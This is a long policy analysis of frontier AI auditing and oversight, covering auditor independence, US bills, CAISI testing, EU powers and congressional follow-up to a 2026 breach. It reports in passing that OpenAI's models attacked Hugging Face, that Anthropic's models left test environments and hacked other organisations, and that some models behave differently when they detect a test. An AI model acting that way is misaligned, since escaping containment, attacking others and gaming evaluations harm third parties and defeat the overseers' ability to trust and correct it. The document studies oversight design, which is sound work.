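SB 315 bars a developer and its auditor from holding a financial interest in each other and bars audit fees that depend on the result. The FRONTIER Act has the same rules for compliance audits. For IVOs, it leaves the details to the Under Secretary, who would have to determine that an applicant is independent of the AI industry before licensing it.

These rules don't address an auditor's desire to be rehired by the client the next year, which remains even when the fee is flat. A trial in India found that this incentive can ruin an audit system.

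The state of Gujarat requires many polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions and reports to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes an experiment that randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. Plants in one group kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool, and sent other engineers to repeat some of the readings. In the second year, the researchers also paid these auditors more for accuracy.

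Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely pass a plant. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly when the factory had not picked them.

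The trial changed several things at once, so its results don't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment alone. Repeating the readings probably mattered a great deal, and that would be harder with AI. A second engineer can check a reading by measuring the same chimney, but competent auditors might honestly disagree about whether a safety framework is adequate, which makes a dishonest opinion difficult to prove.

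A simple calculation shows how assignment and rechecking work together. Let *k* be the added chance that an honest bad report loses the auditor its client, and *V* the future fees from that client. Let *q* be the chance that someone rechecks a false report and exposes it, and *P* what the auditor then loses. The auditor gains by hiding a problem when

*k* × *V* > *q* × *P*.

Suppose an auditor's future fees are $25 million and an honest report adds 40 percentage points to the chance of losing them. Honesty then costs the auditor $10 million on average. If rechecks expose one false report in ten, and an exposed auditor loses a licence worth $50 million, the expected penalty is only $5 million, so the auditor gains by hiding the problem. Exposing one in four would raise the expected penalty to $12.5 million and make honesty the better choice. If the regulator assigned the auditors, an honest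 report would not put future fees at risk, and even rare rechecks would be enough to deter false reports.

Neither SB 315 nor the FRONTIER Act assigns auditors. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings, but it sets no minimum number of these checks. If the Under Secretary never ordered one, IVOs would be in much the same position as Gujarat's old auditors.

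### What the auditor can see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes what a thorough audit of an AI developer would involve. Auditors would need to interview staff and have secure access to confidential information, including the inside of models, the training process, and records of how the company divides its computing power. They would also look at the whole company, because a model can do damage without being released. An audit of OpenAI's products alone would not have covered the research prototype involved in the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face.

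Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance (AAL-1 to AAL-4), which indicate how far an audit's conclusions can be trusted. At AAL-1, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. AAL-2 requires auditors to see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at how the company manages risk. They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

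AAL-4 is the only level at which auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about something important. Brundage and colleagues say that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. Legislators who require audits in 2028 may therefore get useful evidence about a developer, but should not expect proof that it has hidden nothing. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models or certify products and that could gain from a larger market for audits, but they are frank about how little current audits can guarantee.

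SB 315 gives auditors "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work but does not mention interviews or access to computer systems, so a developer could argue that handing over documents is enough. The FRONTIER Act avoids that argument by listing records, personnel and systems for both of its audits. In a compliance audit, the developer could still forbid note-taking and make auditors read documents on its premises. Any restrictions it placed on an IVO would have to be reasonable and narrow, and the IVO's report would have to describe those that significantly limited its work. Readers could then judge what the report might have missed, as they could with the outside review of the July breach.

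### Who reads the report and what follows

Under SB 315, the developer receives the audit report first. Within 30 days it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and Attorney General. If these officials ask for the auditor's report, they also receive a version "with redactions". The developer decides what to remove, but only for reasons listed in the law. Officials who suspect that it removed too much might have to go to court to find out.

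The FRONTIER Act is unclear about whether the Under Secretary would see an unredacted compliance report. One clause gives the Under Secretary access to a redacted report, while another requires developers to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, where Brundage works, called the bill a step in the right direction but wanted its sponsors to clarify some of the auditing provisions, according to *What They're Saying*, published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

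IVO reports would be more useful to the regulator because the IVO would have to send the full report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not withhold unfavorable findings. Neither the bill nor the statute requires full audit reports to go to a legislature. Members of Congress and the Illinois General Assembly would see only the public version unless an official or a committee obtained more.

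A developer that received a critical IVO report would have 14 days to explain what it planned to do. The IVO would then have seven days to say whether the plan was adequate, and the Under Secretary would receive that opinion within 30 days of the original report. The bill would fine a developer up to $1 million a day for refusing to hire an IVO, denying it access or failing to respond, but would not directly fine a developer for rejecting the IVO's advice. The Under Secretary's rules could require some corrective action, and an imminent catastrophic risk could lead to an emergency order. Without such rules, a developer could answer every report on time and still leave a serious but less urgent problem unsolved.

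The bill puts more direct pressure on the IVO. The Under Secretary would have to revoke its licence if a model it had verified turned out to fall short of the standard, unless the IVO had reported the weakness and the developer had ignored its advice. This gives an IVO a strong reason to report problems, but it may also encourage long lists of trivial ones, because the IVO could lose its licence over anything it left out.

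Victims of a catastrophe, by contrast, could rarely sue the IVO. They would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury, and an IVO that had followed the rules would be immune. Without some protection, few firms would accept work that might expose them to billions of dollars in claims. But the protection leaves loss of the licence as the main deterrent to careless work, and the Under Secretary might hesitate to revoke a licence if that left several developers without an IVO.

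Accounting already has this problem. The collapse of Arthur Andersen in 2002 reduced the group of largest American audit firms from five to four. In 2005 prosecutors settled a criminal tax fraud case against KPMG, avoiding a trial that could have reduced the group to three.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

Aviation shows what can go wrong when a regulator relies on others to check safety. The FAA lets employees of aircraft manufacturers certify much of the manufacturers' work on its behalf. Boeing used this system for the 737 MAX. The aircraft's flight-control software, MCAS, could push the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. Two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

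Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development. In a 2021 settlement of a criminal charge, the company admitted that two of its pilots had misled FAA pilot-training officials about the change. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, and a jury acquitted him. An investigation by the House transportation committee also uncovered a 2016 company survey of Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA. Of those who responded, 39% said they had felt undue pressure.

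Congress shared some responsibility. It had pressed the FAA for years to delegate more, and a law signed 24 days before the first crash pushed the agency further. In December 2020, after the House investigation, Congress required the FAA to approve the individual employees who do the delegated work and prohibited companies from interfering with them.

An IVO would be more independent than a Boeing employee because it would be a separate organisation with several possible clients. But the FAA also lost track of a design that changed after officials first assessed it, and independence would not prevent that. AI models and the software around them change far more often than aircraft do. The FRONTIER Act would require an IVO to file a new report within seven days of deciding that an earlier finding no longer held, but the IVO would first have to notice the change, and the regulator would need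 enough in-house expertise to understand it.

### Testing by the federal government

A government can also test models itself. The main American testing office is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

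CAISI can test these companies' models before and after release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* reports that developers may supply versions with their safeguards reduced or removed. This lets testers see what a model can do when an ordinary version might refuse to answer. Government testers can also use classified knowledge about weapons that a private auditor would rarely have. But the agreements are voluntary, and a bad result does not by itself stop a release.

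Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), added another voluntary arrangement in June. It directed officials to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order says these provisions do not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

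Goryachev (2026) says in a blog post, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, that officials took Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI through the finished arrangement in early August. The arrangement's main test concerns hacking, so a model that was unusually good at designing biological viruses but no better at breaking into computers might not qualify. The threshold is also secret, so most legislators cannot tell whether the executive has set it sensibly.

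The executive has shown it can restrict models by other means. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models because of an undisclosed security concern. Officials later described the concern as a narrow way of bypassing the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide within hours. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days of private negotiations.

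*Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) reproduces a letter in which five Democratic senators objected to the secrecy. They asked which officials decided whether a model was too dangerous, what legal authority those officials used and how a company could challenge their decisions. Companies that have seen the Commerce Department restrict a model may not feel free to refuse a voluntary test. The government was examining frontier models, but these senators did not know how it reached its decisions, so its patrol did little to inform Congress.

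### The Senate's attempts to require testing

Several senators have tried to put government testing into law. In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy. Developers would have to submit information about advanced systems before deploying them (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First*, 2025).

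Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the Secure AI Act in July 2026. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains that the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to a model at least 21 days before putting it on the market. The bill's text (U.S. Senate, 2026) defines a frontier model by how well it performs, or could perform after modification, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. This definition can cover dangerous models that fall below a computing threshold, but a developer might not know whether the law covered its model until someone tested it.

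Another Warner bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, would have given the government 45 days' access before release. On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the commerce committee, objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). There was no vote, so the objection does not show how many senators opposed the idea.

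Cruz was negotiating a different bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. According to a Reuters account relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the draft would legally require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws.

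The negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar wanted to require developers to work with government experts. The talks had stalled by the end of September, and Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that his committee could not take up a bill until after the November election.

The power to block a release is of little use if testers cannot finish in time. OpenAI's blueprint would require CAISI to evaluate models before release, but a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, and CAISI could not block a release even if it finished. Khan observes that such a requirement would bind developers only if CAISI had enough staff to keep up. Shortly afterwards, Anthropic proposed a stricter system in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that failed testing.

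As a rough estimate, if five developers each released six significant models a year, testing all 30 for 45 days each would take 1,350 days, or nearly four teams working all year. Congress could plausibly pay for four teams, though it might struggle to recruit them. If it funded two, they could test only about half the models on time, and the government would have to delay the rest or let them through untested.

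### The European power to evaluate

The European Commission can test a general-purpose AI model on the EU market without the developer's permission. Article 92 of the AI Act allows this if the documents the Commission has requested do not show whether the provider is following the law, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. Its AI Office can use its own staff or appoint outside experts, and can demand access to the model and its source code. A provider that refuses could face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

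This power is closer to a police investigation than a regular patrol, since the Act does not require the Commission to test every model or to test any on a schedule. The EU's voluntary code of practice partly fills this gap by normally requiring signatories to have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. The company still chooses the evaluator, but it has to consider that the Commission might repeat the work. In the Gujarat trial, auditors became more honest when they faced repeat readings.

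### Whether inspections change behaviour

Random government inspections have made American workplaces safer. California's workplace safety agency inspects some employers in dangerous industries at random. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but did not. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and injury costs by 26%. The researchers found no sign that the inspected firms lost jobs or sales.

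More inspections do not always help. Duflo and colleagues ran another trial in Gujarat, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018). They randomly assigned half of 960 plants to receive enough extra visits to reach the legal minimum. The regulator became more than twice as likely to inspect these plants and to cite them for violations. But it was no more likely to impose costly penalties, and average pollution did not fall significantly.

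The extra visits also went to ordinary plants, whereas inspectors had already been using their own judgement to find the worst polluters. Duflo and colleagues estimate that visits chosen by the inspectors reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits would have. Random inspections are fairer and harder to predict, but inspectors can achieve more when they have good information about where to look.

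CAISI resembles the extra inspectors in Gujarat because it can find a problem but cannot impose a penalty. A testing office would do better if it received incident reports and employees' warnings, which could help it choose which models to examine first. The comparison with California is less certain because a workplace inspector knows that a missing machine guard is dangerous and how to fix it, while AI testers are still working out what to look for.

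### Shortages, old tests and assigned evaluators

SB 315's auditors must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Most of these people work for the developers, which can pay them more than auditors or governments can. MultiState notes that Illinois's 2028 start date gives the field about a year and a half to build that expertise. The FRONTIER Act would let an IVO hire specialists for parts of an assessment while remaining responsible for all of it. This could help a small market, but it would not increase the number of specialists.

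The shortage also encourages capture, in which a regulator or auditor comes to serve the industry it oversees. Evaluators may hope to work for a developer later, or depend on developers to explain how their models work. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop its testing methods together with the companies it tests. Khan accepts that this could be a quick way to close the knowledge gap, but argues that the government could instead acquire the expertise to evaluate models on its own. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for people who move between auditors and developers. They also propose a body to oversee the auditors, like the one Congress created for accountants after the Enron scandal.

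Test results also go out of date. A model that could not help with a cyberattack in January may be able to by March if its developer connects it to better tools. Brundage and colleagues would attach conditions to every audit finding and withdraw the finding automatically when those conditions no longer hold. They would also combine occasional deep reviews with automated monitoring and extra reviews after major changes. Khan notes that some dangers have no agreed measure, including loss of control and how far AI is speeding up its own development. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test.

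Having the government assign evaluators would directly address their incentive to please the developers they evaluate. Developers could pay into a common fund, and the regulator could choose each developer's evaluator at random for a term of several years. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015, after the trial.

Developers could reasonably object that they would have to share valuable secrets with a firm they had not chosen, and that a new evaluator would need months to learn how the company worked. An administration with a grudge against a developer might also pick a hostile evaluator. Anthropic, which the Department of Defense has excluded from its contracts, would have cause to worry about that. A genuinely random draw from a licensed pool would prevent an administration from picking the evaluator, and longer terms would reduce the time evaluators spend learning.

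The small size of the industry is a harder problem. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and many auditors, whereas Khan counts roughly five frontier laboratories. If only two or three IVOs had the necessary skills, each would soon know every developer well, and assigning them at random would change little. Khan suggests that with so few companies, the government could run the assessments itself, perhaps faster and with more independence than a private market built from scratch. But an administration that wanted to be lenient with the industry could then weaken every assessment at once, which would be harder if some evaluators worked outside the government.

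## Whether legislatures keep oversight going

Government evaluators would help only as long as a legislature paid for them and read their findings. By early December 2026, members of Congress had questioned AI executives and drafted dozens of AI bills, but Congress had not passed a law on frontier models or created a body to oversee them.

### Congress and AI from June to December 2026

Some of the legislative work began before the July breach. On 10 June, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that some Democrats wanted to compromise with Republicans while others wanted sweeping regulation. A leading House Democrat had already undercut the draft by Obernolte and Trahan. On 25 June, the House science committee approved a batch of AI bills, including one to write CAISI, the federal testing office, into law.

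Members introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. By 3 August a House cybersecurity panel had asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for a briefing, according to Reuters' *US House panel seeks briefing on OpenAI’s AI agent security breach* (2026).

On 10 August, 19 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, to schedule open hearings where the heads of the largest AI companies would testify under oath. Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's models had also left their test environments and hacked other organisations, in three incidents that Anthropic had taken months to detect. The members could only ask, because the majority party's committee chairs decide which hearings to hold. A California Assembly committee questioned a state official about the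 OpenAI breach the same day.

Activity peaked in September. Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who chaired a Senate homeland security subcommittee, opened an investigation of OpenAI (Solender and Curi, *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach*, 2026). He sent the company 16 questions and gave it until 1 October to answer (The News International, *OpenAI faces senate probe after Rogue AI agents breach Hugging Face*, 2026). Senators from both parties sent OpenAI separate demands for information (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and similar warnings from other AI employees then revived several older bills.

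The leaders who control the legislative calendar did not share this urgency. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Johnson had signalled the House would not act before a six-week recess ending after Election Day. Johnson said that AI companies "can self-police", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, did not expect a vote either. Several senators told Roll Call that their party had not discussed AI regulation in depth at its policy lunch on 15 September.

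The next day, ten House members, three of them Republicans, sent a letter urging House leaders to act. They wrote that committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan AI bills (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to seek unanimous consent for a bill requiring companies to build a "kill switch" that they, not the government, would control. He said a broader AI bill would be impossible before the midterms and probably also in the weeks after them (Everett and Gold, *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, 2026).

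The talks between Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar stalled later that month, and Cruz told Everett and Gold that he was frustrated.

Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI agents on 30 September. It invited Altman, but he declined to appear, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). Hawley suggested that developers should pay for any damage their systems cause, while other senators disagreed over whether slowing AI would let China take the lead. The day before the hearing, Toh (2026) argued in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* for a broader inquiry into systemic failures that could lead to regulation.

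In October, Democratic committee leaders in the House wrote to five developers, asking them to describe their security practices and report cases where AI tools had done things their designers did not intend. An incident reporting law would require roughly the same information, but the developers faced no penalty for not replying.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reports that they planned bills on independent testing, liability and the electricity costs of data centres, and wanted to compel industry leaders to testify. On 20 November, Senate Democrats were still debating how to set up guardrails quickly, according to the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). Two weeks later, the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia,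 Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) reported that the party was still arguing that AI's growth demanded action.

### Has attention faded?

It is too early to tell whether legislatures will keep oversight going. If attention rises after a shock and then fades, as predicted, the decline should be visible two or three years after an incident, but fewer than five months had passed. There were also new alarms, including Coxon's resignation and OpenAI's dismissal of safety researchers. Attention could therefore have stayed high because new shocks followed earlier ones, which would be consistent with the prediction.

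The June votes fit this pattern less well, because the science committee approved the CAISI bill unanimously when there was no scandal to respond to, and Obernolte and Trahan had published their draft weeks before the breach. Elections may also sustain interest between accidents. In a letter of 19 November, Senator Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, called the time before the next presidential election a "two-year audition" for his party and listed AI safety as one of three priorities (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). If voters keep caring about AI, legislators who want re-election have a reason to keep working on it even in a year without accidents.

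The breach also did not lead to a law as quickly as the tyre scandal had. President Clinton signed new legislation 84 days after Firestone announced its recall on 9 August 2000. By 5 December 2026, 137 days had passed without a new law since OpenAI named its models as the attackers. Many members of Congress wanted to act, but Johnson and President Trump did not. Even when many legislators respond to an alarm, little can come of it if the few who schedule votes are not persuaded.

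The economist Anthony Downs described a similar rise and fall in public attention in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). People become alarmed about a problem, learn how much a solution would cost, and lose interest. But Downs noticed that the institutions created during the alarm usually survive it and keep having some effect. If AI follows the same pattern, the institutions Congress creates while it is interested will matter more than how long its interest lasts.

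### The proposals for a select committee

Several Democrats wanted Congress to start by creating a committee on AI. Ted Lieu had privately proposed a bipartisan House select committee to his party's leaders, Solender reported. In the Senate, Ruben Gallego called for a committee with leaders from both parties and a duty to recommend legislation, according to his office. Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, wanted one to coordinate AI policy, according to Keith (2026), in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*. Hickenlooper raised the idea with Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen during the contest for majority leader, and argued that such a committee would keep a "constant spotlight on AI".

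The proposal suits divided government because either chamber can create a committee by its own vote, without the president's signature. It would also give one committee the main responsibility for a subject that fifteen committees now share.

The chairs of those committees have reason to object, since a new panel would compete with them for witnesses, staff and publicity. When House Democrats created a select committee on climate change in 2007, John Dingell, who chaired the energy committee, said such panels were as useful as "feathers on a fish". The House gave the new committee no power to advance bills, which protected Dingell's control over legislation. Republicans closed it when they took control of the House in 2011. Democrats created a second committee without that power in 2019, and Republicans let it end in 2023.

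AI would raise the same conflict. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate commerce committee, and Zoe Lofgren, who is seeking to chair the House science committee, have their own plans for AI. Hickenlooper's letter describes a committee that would "complement" the existing ones, which suggests he expected resistance.

The Senate's intelligence committee shows how such a body can last. The Senate created it in 1976, after an investigation exposed abuses by the spy agencies, and it is still operating. It can write legislation and authorises the agencies' budgets, so it has work every year whether or not there is a scandal. The Senate also reserved eight of the original 15 seats for members of four existing committees, which gave those committees a share in its work. An AI committee that could only hold hearings would be more like the climate panels, and a Republican majority could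 end it just as easily.

### Why one safety board survived

David Lewis found in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) that 62% of the federal agencies created after 1946 no longer existed by 1997. A major cause was that an agency's opponents replaced its supporters in power. The histories of three bodies suggest what helps one survive such a change, though three cases cannot prove a general rule.

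The National Transportation Safety Board began investigating crashes in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation. Congress later decided that the board could not properly investigate a department it belonged to, and made it independent from 1975. The law gives the board steady work, since the United States has over a thousand civil aviation accidents a year, most of which never make the national news. A 1996 law also made it responsible for coordinating help for air crash victims' families, who have since become some of its strongest supporters. Pilots and airlines have an interest in the board's work because they need passengers to trust aviation, and members of Congress have one because they fly home most weekends.

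The board's statute did not stop President Trump from dismissing its vice chair in May 2025, and the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling makes such dismissals easier. But the board kept its investigators, powers and budget of roughly $140 million a year, and a president could not abolish it unless Congress changed the law.

The Cyber Safety Review Board was modeled on the transport board but lacked this legal foundation. In May 2021, President Biden directed the Department of Homeland Security by executive order to create it, and it started work in February 2022 with members from government and industry. The best known of its three reviews, published in April 2024, blamed avoidable mistakes by Microsoft for a Chinese intrusion into American officials' email. Two months later, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a House committee that the company accepted responsibility for every problem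 the board identified.

That hearing shows how an expert body can help legislators, who could ask about the faults without having to find them first. The Biden administration had asked Congress in 2023 to put the board into law and give it limited subpoena power, but Congress did not. In January 2025, the Trump administration ended the board with a memo that dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees. The board was investigating a Chinese break-in at American telephone companies at the time.

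The Office of Technology Assessment closed even though it had been established by statute. Congress created it in 1972 to give legislators technical advice, and a board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans ran it. The office produced about 750 reports on subjects from missile defence to medical technology. In 1995 a new Republican majority that had promised to shrink government ended its funding. The office had cost about $22 million a year, around 1% of Congress's spending on itself, but closing it let the majority show that it was starting its cuts with Congress.

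Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created the Office of Technology Assessment, so the office is still authorized but has no funding. Bruce Bimber's *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) describes how it tried to survive by staying neutral between the parties, which limited its enemies but didn't win it many defenders. The office worked mainly for committee leaders, and its long reports often arrived after members had made up their minds. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, expanded its own science and technology team, which took over some of the work. It could do this because it also does many other things that legislators want.

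| Body | Legal basis | Money | Main supporters | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Transportation Safety Board | Its own statute | About $140 million a year | Victims' families, pilots, airlines, travellers | Still operating |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | Executive order | No appropriation of its own | Security experts and some officials | Closed in January 2025 |
| Office of Technology Assessment | Its own statute, never repealed | About $22 million in its last year | Committee leaders and scientists | Lost its funding in 1995 |
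| CAISI | Decision by the Commerce Department | Up to $10 million appropriated for fiscal 2026 | Developers and some members of both parties | Operating; bill pending |

When a statute establishes an oversight body, opponents must win a vote to close it, but they can cut off its funding by leaving it out of the next budget. Supporters matter most in the second case, because someone has to act as a fire alarm by noticing the missing money and complaining.

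### CAISI's uncertain footing

CAISI has survived one change of president. The Commerce Department created it in late 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, following a Biden executive order that Trump revoked on his first day back in office. The department kept the institute and renamed it CAISI in June 2025. It was part of NIST, a much older agency with its own legal authority, and the new administration used it for national security testing. But a later Secretary of Commerce could close it or change its purpose without asking Congress.

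The House science committee's bill would make that harder. It would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The end date would give Congress a reason to review the centre's work before renewing the funding. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, but Trahan's office has put the centre's current budget at $15 million, so the two figures may count different funds.

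Obernolte, who sponsored the bill, called $20 million for CAISI "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the limit on how many technical experts it could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, favoured more money but did not want a dispute over it to endanger the bill. Members of both parties could easily agree that CAISI should exist, but they postponed deciding how much more money to give it.

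If one technical employee costs $400,000 a year, including computing and overheads, $10 million pays for 25 people and $100 million for 250. Even the $100 million would only be authorised, and Congress would still have to appropriate it. The Office of Technology Assessment's history suggests that members who want CAISI to last should worry about the yearly appropriation at least as much as the statute.

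A unanimous committee vote has not been enough to pass such a bill before. In 2024 the Senate commerce committee and the House science committee each approved a bill to put the centre or a similar body into law. Neither bill received a vote in its full chamber.

CAISI has an organised constituency. In October 2024 more than 60 companies, universities and nonprofits, including OpenAI and Anthropic, asked Congress to make the institute permanent. Developers like dealing with one expert federal office, and a good test result can reassure their customers. They might support it less if CAISI gained the power to delay a release. The transport board can risk annoying an aircraft manufacturer because victims' families and pilots will defend it, but the people a future AI model might harm cannot organise in the same way.

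CAISI could build other support by publishing results that people outside the industry use. Banks and hospitals, for example, might want to know which models can break into their computers. Classified tests will not build this support, because most of the people who would benefit from them will never see the findings.

### What divided government changes in January 2027

Political scientists have long disagreed about whether Congress investigates more when the president belongs to the other party. In *Divided We Govern* (1991), David Mayhew found that high-profile investigations of the executive had been about as common when one party controlled the presidency and both chambers as when control was divided. But in *Divided Government and Congressional Investigations* (2008), Douglas Kriner and Liam Schwartz measured how much committees investigated as well as how often, and found more activity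 under divided government, especially when the majority party was united.

Kriner and Eric Schickler extended the research in *Investigating the President* (2016), which covers more than a century of hearings. They found that divided government had a much stronger effect in the House than in the Senate. They also estimated that 20 more days of investigative hearings in a month reduced the president's approval rating by about 2.5 percentage points. A party that wants to win the next presidential election therefore has a motive to investigate even without an accident. McGrath's work on oversight hearings, some of it with MacDonald, is consistent with these findings.

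All of this suggests that House committees will be busy in 2027, but it is weaker evidence of how closely they will watch AI developers, because the research covers investigations of the executive. Democrats can embarrass the president by asking how officials decide which models are too dangerous, or why the government relies on voluntary tests. They gain less from spending months investigating a developer's internal monitoring. Hawley's investigation does not fit the usual pattern, since he was a Republican investigating a private company under a Republican president.

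Hawley's inquiry also shows how a change of majority can interrupt oversight. He will lose his chairmanship in January, and whoever replaces him can continue the investigation or drop it. The new chairs will at least have stronger tools, such as subpoenas, than the letters Democrats sent in October. Altman could decline an invitation in September, but he could not lawfully ignore a valid subpoena.

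Passing a law will be much harder than holding hearings. According to Hickenlooper's letter, the Democrats would have at most 56 Senate seats. They would need at least four Republican votes to reach the 60 that most bills require, and at least 11 to override a veto if all senators voted. Ed Mills, an analyst quoted in Claims Journal, thinks legislation is more likely than people expect and that Democrats might attach it to one of the bills Congress must pass each year. Congress could fund CAISI the same way, because a president who opposes new regulation may still sign a budget that includes the funding.

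### The staff behind the hearings

A committee that wants to investigate also needs staff to read the documents. The Republican majority that closed the Office of Technology Assessment also cut the staff of the House's standing committees, from roughly 2,100 people in 1993 to fewer than 1,300 in 1995. Congress's audit office shrank too, from more than 5,000 employees in the early 1990s to about 3,300 by 2000. Later majorities did not restore the House committees to their former size.

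In *Legislative Capacity and Executive Unilateralism* (2016), Alexander Bolton and Sharece Thrower found that presidents issued fewer executive orders under divided government than under unified government after the Second World War, when Congress had built up its staff and budgets. Before then, they had issued more under divided government. Other things also changed in the 1940s, so staff and budgets may not explain the whole difference. Still, the finding suggests that an opposing majority restrains a president only if it has the resources to do so.

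A select committee on AI would not need a very large staff. Suppose it had 20 staff who each worked 1,800 hours a year, and each hour of hearings took 100 hours of preparation. They could support 360 hours of hearings a year, or 90 four-hour days. If they spent half their time reading audit reports and following up tips, they could still support 45 days. A few of them would have to understand how developers train and test models, and the committee would have to compete with developers to hire them.

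The number of hearing days is an imperfect measure of oversight. A committee could learn less from 45 days of members' speeches than from five days of hearings for which staff had found the right emails. Legislators who want oversight to last should protect the salaries of the staff who review documents, which attract much less notice than a new committee.

### Brussels and Sacramento

The European Parliament, unlike Congress, has a schedule for overseeing AI. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act requires the European Commission to report to Parliament every year on whether the lists of banned and high-risk uses need changing. By August 2028 the Commission must also evaluate whether its AI Office has enough powers to do its job. These dates should bring members back to the subject even if nothing goes wrong.

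Members from the Parliament's internal market and civil liberties committees also formed a working group to monitor how the Commission carries out the Act. They can question officials and send written questions, which the Commission is supposed to answer within three or six weeks, depending on urgency. In March 2025 several of the Act's negotiators complained to the Commission that a draft code of practice would make it voluntary for developers to assess some serious risks that the law was meant to make them address. They remembered the bargain they had made and suspected agency drift.

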